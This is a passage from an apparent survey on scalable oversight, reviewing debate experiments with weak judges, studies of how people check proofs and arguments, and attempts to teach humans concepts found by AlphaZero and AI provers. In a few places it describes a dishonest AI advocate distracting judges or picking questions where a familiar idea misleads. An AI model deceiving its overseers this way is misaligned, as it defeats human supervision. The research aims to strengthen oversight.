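Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, ran a test much like the one Valentine had proposed. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem and argues for it. A second copy, the critic, states whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge, which can see the problem and the solution, decides whether the solution is correct. The comparison procedure, consultancy, has no critic. No model has to defend an assigned answer, so consultancy is a fairer baseline here than in most earlier experiments.

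The problems came from a collection of 976 programming problems and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. The researchers could check every solution in both collections automatically.

They measured the judges' performance by macro-F1 rather than accuracy. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect," the F1 score is

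F1 = 2 × (right uses of the verdict) / (all uses of the verdict + all cases that deserved it)

Macro-F1 is the average of a judge's F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect," so a judge who approves everything gets a low score. If the proposer is right 74% of the time, that judge has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of about 0.42, the average of about 0.85 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect."

The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, on a scale from 0 to 100.

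| Problems | Advocates | Judge | Advocate alone (% solved) | Judge alone (% solved) | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 | 65.2 | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 | 59.0 | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 12.5 | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 28.8 | +15.7 |

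The three large improvements were statistically significant, and the two small changes were not. With a simpler prompt, the first pair improved by 7.3 points instead of 14.0. In the successful pairs, the critic mainly made the judge less likely to approve wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

A large gap in ability did not guarantee that criticism would help. Qwen3.5-35B solved 13 percentage points more of the programming problems than its judge, a wider gap than in the successful programming pair, but its criticism did not help. Elasky and colleagues found that two other conditions explained the results better. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge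 at judging correctness, and once the critic had spoken, the judge did much less checking of its own and instead summarized the criticism.

The researchers present this as a hypothesis because there were only five pairs. In every pair, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the experiment cannot show whether one alone would be enough. The successful pairs were also the most capable, so general ability might explain part of the result.

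These judges lacked skill. They could see the problem and the whole solution, and the critic had no private source to quote. The critic increased their usable information by making it easier for them to use evidence they already had. The results therefore count against the view that debate helps only by delivering missing facts. Weak advocates and careless judges may partly explain the earlier failures in tests with nothing hidden.

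It is less clear whether the critic ever had to overcome a missing concept. A judge might not know the algorithm behind a program or might not have found the rule of a puzzle. But a critic can name an input on which the program gives the wrong output, or an example grid that contradicts the solution, and the judge can check this without understanding the algorithm or finding the rule. If a criticism depended on a concept the judge lacked, and the critic could offer no such test, the judge might have to treat it as testimony.

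The experiment also raises doubts about how much rebuttals help the judge. When Elasky and colleagues removed them and showed the judge only the proposed solution and the critic's first response, the judge did about as well. The rebuttals in the 2022 study had not helped either, and Kenton's judges were as accurate after one round as after three. But none of these experiments used the rounds to divide a long argument into single steps, as in the theory of debate.

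### People judging claims about unfamiliar technology

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technological topics, including nuclear fusion, supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. One statement in each pair was true. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. The copies used their own knowledge and had no source to quote. The researchers told the judges not to look anything up.

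Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that people had or had not built reliable supersonic aircraft. The specific statements followed from these beliefs. Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never worked will tend to believe that in the 1970s the United States only researched them. In fact, it banned supersonic passenger flights that decade. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with correct and incorrect general beliefs. Each participant judged only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier results which kinds of claims to trust.

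| | Participants | Right before (%) | Right after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| – with a correct general belief | 47 | 61.7 | 70.2 |
| – with an incorrect general belief | 45 | 20.0 | 44.4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3 | 48.8 |

After a debate, 19 participants had changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4 had changed from right to wrong. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.028). In consultancy, the single advocate raised participants' average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale but did not make them more accurate, since about as many changed to the wrong answer as to the right one.

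The final score of 57.6% is modest. With 92 participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the score expected from guessing. The debate group also started about ten points below the consultancy group, and the difference between their final scores is small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that debate moved people toward the correct answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them good judges.

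Michael's judges scored much higher, at 84%, but hiding the text is only one of several differences between the studies. Michael's judges saw verified quotations, could ask questions and learned the correct answer after each debate. Carro's participants read two conflicting accounts and could not verify either. The answer key in Carro's study was also less certain, because Carro and colleagues wrote the statements and no specialist checked them.

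A separate group of 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different part of the same topic. After a debate about American policy on supersonic flight, for example, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The group was right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the debated question, though this was not reliably better than chance. Answering a new question correctly can be a sign of understanding, but anyone who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners once carried passengers could work out this answer from that fact alone.

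Carro and colleagues also combined individual verdicts into groups of three and took the majority vote in each. Across 72 groups, the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterward. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 83.3% in groups where most members had started with a correct general belief, and from 19.4% to 41.7%, still worse than guessing, where most had started with an incorrect one. A missing concept is a different problem from a false belief, but it can also mislead most of a group in the same direction.

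Language models gained less from the same debates. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o hardly changed, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not statistically significant. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models had already learned many of the facts and had little room to improve. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it must change an existing belief.

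In other conditions, the researchers instructed models to adopt a correct or an incorrect general belief. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved significantly, by 7 and 10 points, but several others did not. These results are hard to interpret because a model told to believe something false may still have both the fact and the concept, and its verdict may depend on how strictly it follows the instruction.

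The human participants mostly lacked facts, and the opening statements explained the less familiar ideas. For example, both opening statements on mirror molecules described them as having the same atoms as ordinary biological molecules in a mirror-image arrangement. Participants only had to decide whether scientists had made any. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest advocate could point out that Concorde had carried paying passengers since 1976, and anyone could see why that mattered. Removing the hidden text did not create a conceptual gap, because the advocates still supplied facts that the judges could understand immediately.

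## How people judge correct arguments in subjects they have not mastered

Unlike Carro's participants, who mostly needed facts, students who check a short mathematical proof have every step on the page. If readers with plenty of time still accept a faulty proof, more text will not help them. Studies of such readers give some idea of how often people judge correctly when they cannot follow the decisive step.

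### Students checking short proofs

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight university students who were four or five weeks into a course on how to write proofs. Each student read four arguments, written by earlier students, for the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. Only one of the arguments was a proof. The readers had a sheet of the number facts they needed and no time limit. One student spent 15 minutes on the first argument and still misjudged it.

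One of the faulty arguments began correctly, by supposing that n² is a multiple of 3. The next step set n = 3m, which assumes that n is a multiple of 3, and this is what had to be proved. The last step was that n² is a multiple of 3. This proves only the converse of the theorem, which is a different claim, as "every mammal is a dog" is from "every dog is a mammal." At first, only two of the eight students said the argument was not a proof, and four said it was. One student still accepted it at the end and wrote that it was the easiest of the four arguments to understand.

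Most students judged each argument at the beginning and end of two readings, which gave 32 judgments each time.

| | Right | Wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading, beginning | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| First reading, end | 18 | 9 | 5 |
| Second reading, beginning | 23 | 7 | 2 |
| Second reading, end | 26 | 6 | 0 |

Selden and Selden conclude that the first judgments were no better than chance, but they count the nine "unsure" answers as failures. If the students had flipped a coin in those cases, they would have been right about 61% of the time overall. At the end, when the interviewer no longer accepted "unsure," they were right 81% of the time. The improvement was therefore probably closer to 20 percentage points than to the 34 in the raw figures. By the end, all eight students accepted the real proof, and they rejected the faulty arguments 18 times out of 24, so they were not simply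 rejecting everything, which would have scored 75%.

The interviewer, who also taught the course, asked questions during the readings but never revealed which arguments were proofs. One student at first accepted the argument for the converse. After several questions, she thought in silence for half a minute and said that it was not a proof. When the interviewer asked where m had come from, she found the line that assumed n = 3m. She seems to have had the concepts she needed but to have overlooked how they applied, like the reviewer who recognizes a vulnerability once a colleague points to the line.

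Other students may have learned from the interviewer, who also explained some rules of proof writing, such as not using one letter for two different numbers. The study cannot separate the two effects. But students improved greatly within about an hour, which suggests that many of their first mistakes came from inattention or inexperience rather than from a concept they could not grasp. People's first judgments of unfamiliar material can therefore understate how well they would judge it with some help.

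The help came from someone who knew where the mistakes were and wanted the students to find them. In a debate, the honest advocate could ask the same questions, but the dishonest one would try to distract the judge.

### What experienced readers do differently

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock compared 18 first-year mathematics students with 12 research mathematicians. Each participant worked alone, reading six arguments on a screen with no time limit while a camera tracked their eyes. Selden and Selden had used four of the arguments. The table shows how many people accepted each as valid.

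| Argument | Mathematicians (of 12) | Students (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 3, with many errors | 0 | 9 |
| Multiples of 3, proving the converse | 0 | 11 |
| Infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1, with one false claim | 0 | 8 |
| Multiples of 3, the version Selden and Selden call correct | 7 | 11 |
| Multiples of 3, with an unexplained step | 5 | 4 |
| The integral of 1/x, derived as a limit | 6 | 11 |

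The first three arguments contain clear mistakes. The mathematicians rejected them every time, while the students rejected them in 26 of 54 cases (48%). The groups did not differ reliably in reading time, so a lack of time does not explain why the students rejected fewer.

The students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians' eyes moved between lines about 79 times per argument and the students' about 53 times, and most of the extra movements were between neighboring lines. In the argument about primes, the mathematicians were especially likely to look back at the previous line when the next step needed a reason the author had left out. Inglis and Alcock infer that the mathematicians were trying to supply the reason. The students also looked back more at such places, but the difference was smaller. Eye movements do not show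 whether the students failed to notice that a reason was missing or noticed but could not find one.

The argument about primes wrongly claims that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, because it leaves remainder 1 but its only prime factor, 3, leaves remainder 3. All 18 students could have checked this. An opponent who told them to try 9 would probably have changed most of the eight wrong verdicts without teaching anyone number theory. Elasky's critics could similarly name an input on which a program fails. Readers who miss a flaw on their own might therefore still notice it in a debate.

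Correct arguments are harder to defend with an example, since no single example can show that a general claim has no exceptions. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) found a similar asymmetry in an experiment where groups of four and sets of four people working separately tried to work out hidden rules from evidence. The groups matched the best of the four individuals at avoiding hypotheses that the evidence ruled out, but only the second-best at finding the correct rule. The problems required no specialist concepts, so the result is at most a hint that judges may find it easier to reject an error than to recognize a truth.

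The mathematicians' disagreements matter for anyone who wants to use proofs to test judges. Five of the 12 rejected the argument that Selden and Selden consider correct. Another five accepted the one with an unexplained step, which goes straight from "3 divides n times n" to "3 divides n." The step follows from the standard theorem that a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, which some mathematicians may have thought too obvious to mention. The mathematicians split evenly on the argument about the integral, and one objected that it was unclear which definitions the argument relied on. Weber (2008) found less disagreement when eight mathematicians judged the four arguments about multiples of 3. They were unanimous on two, and one or two dissented on each of the others.

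A judge who disagrees with the official verdict on such an argument may have a different standard for how much an author must explain. The three arguments with clear mistakes are a safer test, and the students did about as well on those as they would have by guessing. But they had no advocate to help them, so their 48% is better evidence of how people check arguments alone than of how they would judge a debate.

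### Skilled non-experts with the whole web

The people who read the proofs already had all the information they needed, while the non-experts who were tested on GPQA could search the web freely. GPQA is the set of science questions that Kenton and colleagues used for debates between models. David Rein and colleagues (2023) had specialists write the questions, each with four options, and then gave them to other specialists in the same field and to the non-experts, who were highly skilled people from different fields. The non-experts spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each question.

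The experts were right 65% of the time and the non-experts 34%. Guessing would give 25%, so non-experts with half an hour and access to the web closed only 9 points of the 40-point gap between guessing and expert accuracy. By contrast, readers given the full text of a QuALITY story reach about 90%. The story is nearly all the information they were missing, whereas a physicist with web access still lacks the training needed to answer a chemist's questions.

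This does not prove that the non-experts lacked concepts. Some may never have found the right page and so still lacked information. Others may have understood the material but made a mistake in a long calculation. Rein's team also rewarded the question writers for questions that experts could answer and non-experts could not, so the gap between the two groups is wider than it would be on ordinary questions in the same subjects.

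The non-experts also had to find the answer themselves, without seeing a chemist's explanation of the correct option alongside a plausible argument for a wrong one. The 34% therefore measures how well people answer questions outside their field, and they could be much better at recognizing a correct argument. The figure is still directly relevant to a supervisor who plans to check an AI's scientific claims by searching the literature.

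### When a correct answer persuades a group

Psychologists who study problem-solving in groups have asked when one person with the right answer can convince the others. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis (1986) argued that this depends on four conditions:

1. The group agrees on a system of ideas in which the problem has a solution, such as algebra.
2. The group has enough information to solve the problem within that system.
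3. Members who cannot solve the problem know enough about the system to recognize a correct solution when someone proposes it.
4. The member with the solution has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

The second and third conditions distinguish missing information from missing concepts. Suppose a group has to find the area of a circle from the formula A = πr². If nobody knows the radius, the second condition fails, but telling the group the radius fixes this. If the radius is 5, they can work out that the area is about 78.5. If one member knows the radius but has never learned what π or the raised 2 means, the third condition fails for that member, and repeating the radius or announcing the answer will not help.

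In hidden-text experiments, only the second condition fails, and quotations from the story fix the failure. When an AI argues from a concept its judge lacks, the third condition fails. The first may fail too, because the judge may not share the system of ideas that the argument belongs to.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier show in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* how well arguments can work when all four conditions hold. In one puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. Most people wrongly answer that they cannot tell, because the puzzle does not say whether Linda is married. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she is not, the married Paul is looking at her.

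The researchers analyzed the answers of 185 people, each of whom read one short argument against the answer they had given. Of the 166 who had been wrong, 65 changed to the right answer, and 62 of those could explain why it was right. None of the 19 who had been right changed their minds. To check that the wording was not what persuaded people, the researchers gave the same arguments to people with a slightly different puzzle, in which "cannot tell" was correct. Only one of the 26 who had answered that puzzle correctly changed their answer.

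In another version, closer to a debate, each person read one argument for the right answer and one for the wrong answer. Of the 55 people in the analysis, 5 were right at the start and 26 were right at the end, a recognition accuracy of 47%. This is a large improvement, but more than half still rejected a simple, correct argument made entirely of familiar ideas. When written arguments fail to persuade judges, the reason may not be a missing concept.

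Conversation worked better than a single written argument. In another experiment, 22% of students solved the puzzle alone, and 63% had the right answer after discussing it in small groups. All 11 groups in which at least one member had already been right adopted that answer. The students then tried two new puzzles. The answer to one was "cannot tell," so nobody could solve both just by repeating "yes." Of the 55 students whose groups had reached the right answer, 31 solved both new puzzles. The other 24 had the right answer to the first puzzle but could not reliably apply the reasoning behind it.

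Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that a counterintuitive answer spread through large groups when people could discuss the reasons for it, but little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers.

The groups in these experiments shared a goal, an advantage that a judge in a debate lacks. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion helps most when people disagree but have the same goal. A student who defended the wrong answer to the Linda puzzle was usually making an honest mistake and could be talked out of it, whereas a dishonest AI advocate has no reason to give up.

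### When discussion leads people the wrong way

Trouche and colleagues also tested 151 French children aged about ten. On two arithmetic problems, 14 of the 15 groups that contained a child with the right answer adopted it. On a third problem, only 8 of 13 such groups did. In one version, a collector buys a stamp for 60 euros, sells it for 70, buys it back for 80 and sells it for 90. The profit is 20 euros, but many people say 10, because buying the stamp back for 10 euros more than it sold for looks like a loss.

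The children understood buying and selling, and those with the right answer had good reasons for it. Trouche and colleagues suggest that these children could not explain why the tempting answer was wrong. In an earlier experiment with university students, the share who gave the tempting answer fell from 46% to 12% when the story involved two different objects instead of one bought twice. An honest advocate could do the same by asking the judge to imagine two stamps instead of one. This works because the judge already has a better way of looking at the problem.

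Levin and Druyan (1993) tested something closer to a real conceptual gap. As Trouche and colleagues describe the study, children had to answer a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed, which 13-year-olds had presumably not learned. On a turning wheel, for example, the rim and a point near the center have the same angular speed because they complete each turn in the same time, but the rim moves faster in the ordinary sense because it covers more distance. After discussing the problem, the children gave more wrong answers than before. The more confident children tended to persuade the others, even when the confident ones were wrong.

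Trouche and colleagues doubt that confidence alone explains this. The children who were wrong may have had better arguments, given what the group knew. Someone who has only one idea of speed can defend the wrong answer sensibly, and a listener who shares that idea has no good reason to object. Judges who weigh the arguments carefully could then do worse than judges who guess.

This is the most direct evidence here that people can do worse than chance when they lack a concept, but it covers only children and one kind of problem. It is also unclear whether any child in the groups could have explained the distinction, so the right answer may have had no competent advocate. A physics teacher arguing for it might have reversed the result.

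Only some missing concepts should have this effect. *Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge* (Chi, 2013) distinguishes students whose knowledge is incomplete from students whose existing ideas conflict with what they have to learn. A judge who has never heard of drug resistance has no opinion about the test strip and would probably guess, but the children already had an idea of speed that implied the wrong answer. A dishonest advocate would do best on questions where a familiar idea gives the wrong answer, and could look for such questions.

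### Whether people notice that they do not understand

A judge who cannot follow an argument does less harm by saying so. For *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested university students on humor, grammar and logic. The weakest quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but thought they were at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning proposed that people often need the same skills to recognize good answers as to give them.

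They tested this by asking some of the strongest and weakest students from the grammar test to grade other students' papers. The weak students graded less accurately. The strong students, who had underestimated how well they compared with others, raised their estimates after seeing the papers. The weak students saw the same range of work but did not lower theirs. In a further experiment, training in logic made weak students more realistic about their scores.

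Critics, including Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller (2002), replied that much of the main result could be a statistical effect. Suppose everyone believes they are at the 65th percentile. The weakest quarter is at about the 12th percentile on average and the strongest at about the 88th. The weakest would then overestimate themselves by about 53 points and the strongest would underestimate themselves by about 23, even though weak students would be no worse at judging themselves than anyone else. Test scores also depend partly on luck, so people who had a bad day will seem overconfident even if they know their usual ability.

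This criticism applies mainly to the comparison between estimates and scores. It applies less to the grading experiment, which tested whether the same people changed their estimates after seeing better work. However, that experiment measured where students thought they ranked, not whether they would change a particular answer.

Trouche's results suggest that overconfident people can still change their answers. Among people who got the puzzle with Linda wrong, 42% of the more confident half and 36% of the less confident half changed their minds after reading the correction, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But these people had the concepts they needed to follow the correction.

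Selden and Selden's study of students gives some reason for concern about judges who have not mastered the subject. The students described careful methods for reading proofs, such as checking every step, but their first verdicts were poor. They also relied on a feeling of having understood. Mathematicians find that feeling useful because they have learned from experience when to trust it, but it led one student to prefer the argument for the converse of the theorem. However, the students said they were unsure in nine of their first 32 judgments, so they had some awareness of their limits. If judges in a debate could abstain, they could act on such doubts, but this would not catch faulty arguments that feel clear to them.

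### From concepts some people have to concepts nobody has

In all of these studies, other people already had the concepts that the participants lacked. Mathematicians could identify the faulty proofs, chemists could mark the chemistry questions, and a teacher could have explained angular speed. This makes the experiments possible, but it also makes the participants' situation easier than that of someone supervising an AI whose concepts are entirely new.

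Students accepted about half of the clearly faulty proofs although they knew all the terms in them, and GPQA's non-experts gained little from access to the web, with its many textbooks. People checking arguments alone would probably find it at least as hard to judge ideas that no textbook covers. Familiar but misleading ideas would probably also remain a danger, and could be a worse one. An adult can correct 13-year-olds who confuse two kinds of speed, but no human judge will object to a misleading idea that all of humanity shares.

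The students' recovery is less certain to carry over to concepts that only an AI has. Selden and Selden's interviewer could ask about the letter m because she already knew what was wrong with the argument. Trouche's readers saw arguments by people who had recently solved the same puzzle and described it in words the readers understood. If only the AI had the concept, it would have to supply both the questions and the explanations, and no human expert could check them.

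An AI teacher could offer many different explanations, answer a judge's questions for weeks and invent exercises to find out what the judge had misunderstood. The proof students had about an hour and GPQA's non-experts about half an hour per question, so neither study shows what people could learn from a patient teacher. The participants' scores are a reasonable guide to how a supervisor would do when first meeting an unfamiliar argument, but they are a poor guide to performance after months of study.

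## Whether people can be taught concepts that machines found first

How much a supervisor would gain from months of study depends on whether people can learn a concept that only a machine has. Chess was a natural place to try teaching such concepts because chess programs have outplayed every human since the late 1990s. Since the AI-written proofs of late 2026, professional mathematicians have also been in the position of learning from a machine.

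### Finding the concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked in the network for ideas that human players did not have, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. The researchers define a concept as a concise unit of knowledge that one player can pass on to another and that helps the other solve a task.

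They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart on the Elo rating scale, disagreed about the best move. An idea that decides such a position is probably one that the program learned late in training. For each position, they took the line of play that the search preferred and several lines that it rated worse. They assumed that the preferred line contains more of some concept than the others do, or less of it if the plan is to prevent something. They also assumed that the network represents the concept as a direction, v, among its internal activations. To find v, they solved

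minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations after t moves of the preferred line and of a worse one, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping that sum small sets most entries to zero, so that v contains little that is irrelevant. (A solver also needs some condition that excludes v = 0, which satisfies every inequality.)

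The method worked on concepts that people had already labeled. The inequalities held in 99% of new cases for concepts that describe which pieces are on the board, in 92% for a standard collection of strategic themes, and in 76% for features that the chess program Stockfish uses.

Some of the directions found in this way were not worth teaching because they represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether another program could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it to imitate the final version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. Fifty passes through a small set of examples brought the student to a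 level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 passes of self-play. The test ruled out 97.6% of the concepts.

Another filter measured novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and extracted from each set the main directions, u, along which the activations varied. The novelty of a concept is the difference between two errors:

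min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢ(human)‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢ(AlphaZero)‖²

The score is positive if directions from AlphaZero's games reproduce v better than the same number of directions from human games. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

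The 2% figure does not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the filters also removed concepts that were too familiar or too narrow to be worth teaching, and the student was a program built like its teacher. A positive novelty score shows that positions from human games express a concept less well, but grandmasters may still understand a concept that they rarely use.

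### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues turned the surviving concepts into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution, and gave them to Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have won world titles. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage:

1. The grandmasters solved a set of puzzles without help.
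2. They saw the same puzzles again, now with AlphaZero's move and the continuation it had calculated.
3. They solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts.

The published results are percentages. The counts in the table follow from the number of puzzles each player saw.

| Grandmaster | Right before teaching | Right after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
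| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

If every puzzle were an independent trial, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. But several puzzles share a player and a concept, so they are not independent, and the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle. Schut and colleagues also compared the players only with their own earlier scores, so practice or an easier second set of puzzles could explain part of the improvement. However, the scoring may have hidden some learning, because in the last stage grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose a different one, which counted as a mistake.

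In one puzzle, White can develop a bishop to a good square immediately, and the grandmaster did so. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to attack a knight and provoke Black into pushing a pawn, then retreated it to the good square. The pushed pawn weakens the area around Black's king, which lets White give up the queen several moves later for a lasting advantage. After seeing these moves, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained that the pawn would serve as a "hook" for an attack. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson, and solved two of four afterward.

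The grandmaster evidently had the concepts needed to understand this plan. Provoking a pawn move to create a weakness is an old idea, and Schut and colleagues suggest that the planned queen sacrifice may be the new part. They count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge, and they found that AlphaZero's concepts often combined familiar ones in ways that break the usual principles of play. For example, AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of the pieces and more to space and activity. The experiment is therefore good evidence that experts can learn unfamiliar combinations of concepts they already have, but weaker evidence about concepts that aren't built from human ones.

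A few examples were not always enough to teach even these combinations. One concept involved playing for space while behind in material. Before the lesson, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this theme. In a test puzzle afterward, the same player rejected a pawn advance because Black seemed able to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues concluded that the player had not learned the concept and might have needed more examples.

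The conditions for teaching were unusually good. Schut and colleagues chose top players partly because they could grasp ideas just beyond human play, whereas someone supervising an AI might be closer to a club player. Chess also has a clear result, so players who learned a false lesson would eventually lose games because of it, and nobody had designed AlphaZero to mislead its students. The test was harder than judging a debate in one respect, because the grandmasters had to find the move themselves instead of choosing between two.

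### New words for machine concepts

The chess study avoided language by teaching through examples, but a supervisor who questions an AI or reads its report needs words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people should coin new words for concepts that machines have and humans do not. Chess players can discuss each other's games without long descriptions because they share terms such as "fork" and "pin," which they developed by playing and talking together.

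They expect a new word to help in several ways. It can combine with ordinary language, as "house" does in "houseboat." It can summarize a pattern that is too general to describe activation by activation but too specific for a vague phrase. It also helps keep people from assuming that they already know the machine's concept. Researchers at OpenAI, for example, gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A new word would have reminded readers that the machine's category probably differs from the human one. A judge who mistakes a machine's concept for a familiar one may feel confident about an argument that the judge has misread.

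One objection is that existing words are enough, since people can use them to describe anything new at greater length. Hewitt and his co-authors accept that a long description may exist for any concept, but reply that people could hardly communicate if they had to describe a house every time they mentioned one. This is a better argument that new words are convenient than that they are necessary. If a long description is always possible, a judge could in principle learn any concept from it, given enough time.

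Hewitt and his co-authors also acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. Their example is a move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts and became known as "move 37," but nine years later the researchers wrote that nobody yet understood the general idea behind it.

Later in 2025, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested new words on language models in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. For each of seven concepts, such as flattering answers or one-sentence answers, they added a word to the vocabulary of a small model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. They then adjusted only the numbers that represent that word, using example answers that fit the concept. On average, using the new word in a request moved the model's answers 92% of the way from its usual behavior to that of the examples.

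The researchers then asked the model what each word meant and replaced the word in a request with that description. The descriptions worked almost as well, at 83%. Even the best single-word synonym the model proposed for each concept averaged only 39%.

Some of these synonyms would puzzle a human reader. For the word that stood for one-sentence answers, the model suggested "lack." When the researchers asked for "a lack answer," the model's average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of a larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

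No people took part as learners, so the experiment does not show whether a new word helps a person understand anything. The researchers also chose concepts that humans already had. But the synonyms suggest a possible problem for experiments that use a weaker model as the judge. An explanation that one model finds in its own vocabulary might work on another model but mean nothing to a person. The weaker model would then make a concept look more teachable to people than it is.

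### How long mathematicians take to understand an AI's proof

Between September and November 2026, AI systems proved many well-known open conjectures. Much of this work came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Experts therefore had strong evidence that these arguments, which no human had devised, were correct. The time experts needed to follow the arguments gives some indication of how teachable they are.

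Researchers worked fastest on the exponential-time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of simple conditions, and states that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0. OpenAI announced on October 26 that its model had found a method whose exponent grows only in proportion to

n log log n / √(log n),

which eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n. Two days later, Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. They gave up the best possible bound to make the argument easier to follow, and Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's version to anyone who wanted to understand it.

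Two days understates the effort, because OpenAI had shown the result to outside experts before announcing it, including Russell Impagliazzo, who had proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi in 1999. 许 (2026) reports in the China Science Daily article *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable and that the group produced a clearer one before publication. The group still planned to write a fully human-readable proof and to hold review meetings into 2027. Even so, specialists could restate the main argument in their own way soon after its release, which is better evidence of understanding than a correct verdict would be.

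The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was harder to understand. The conjecture implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI released the proof on October 6 as one of 372 results, and Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had understood almost none of them. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward the conjecture for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. The proof relied on a new error-correcting code, a way of writing information redundantly so that a few checks can reveal errors. She compared it with the two codes specialists would expect and called it "some alien craziness."

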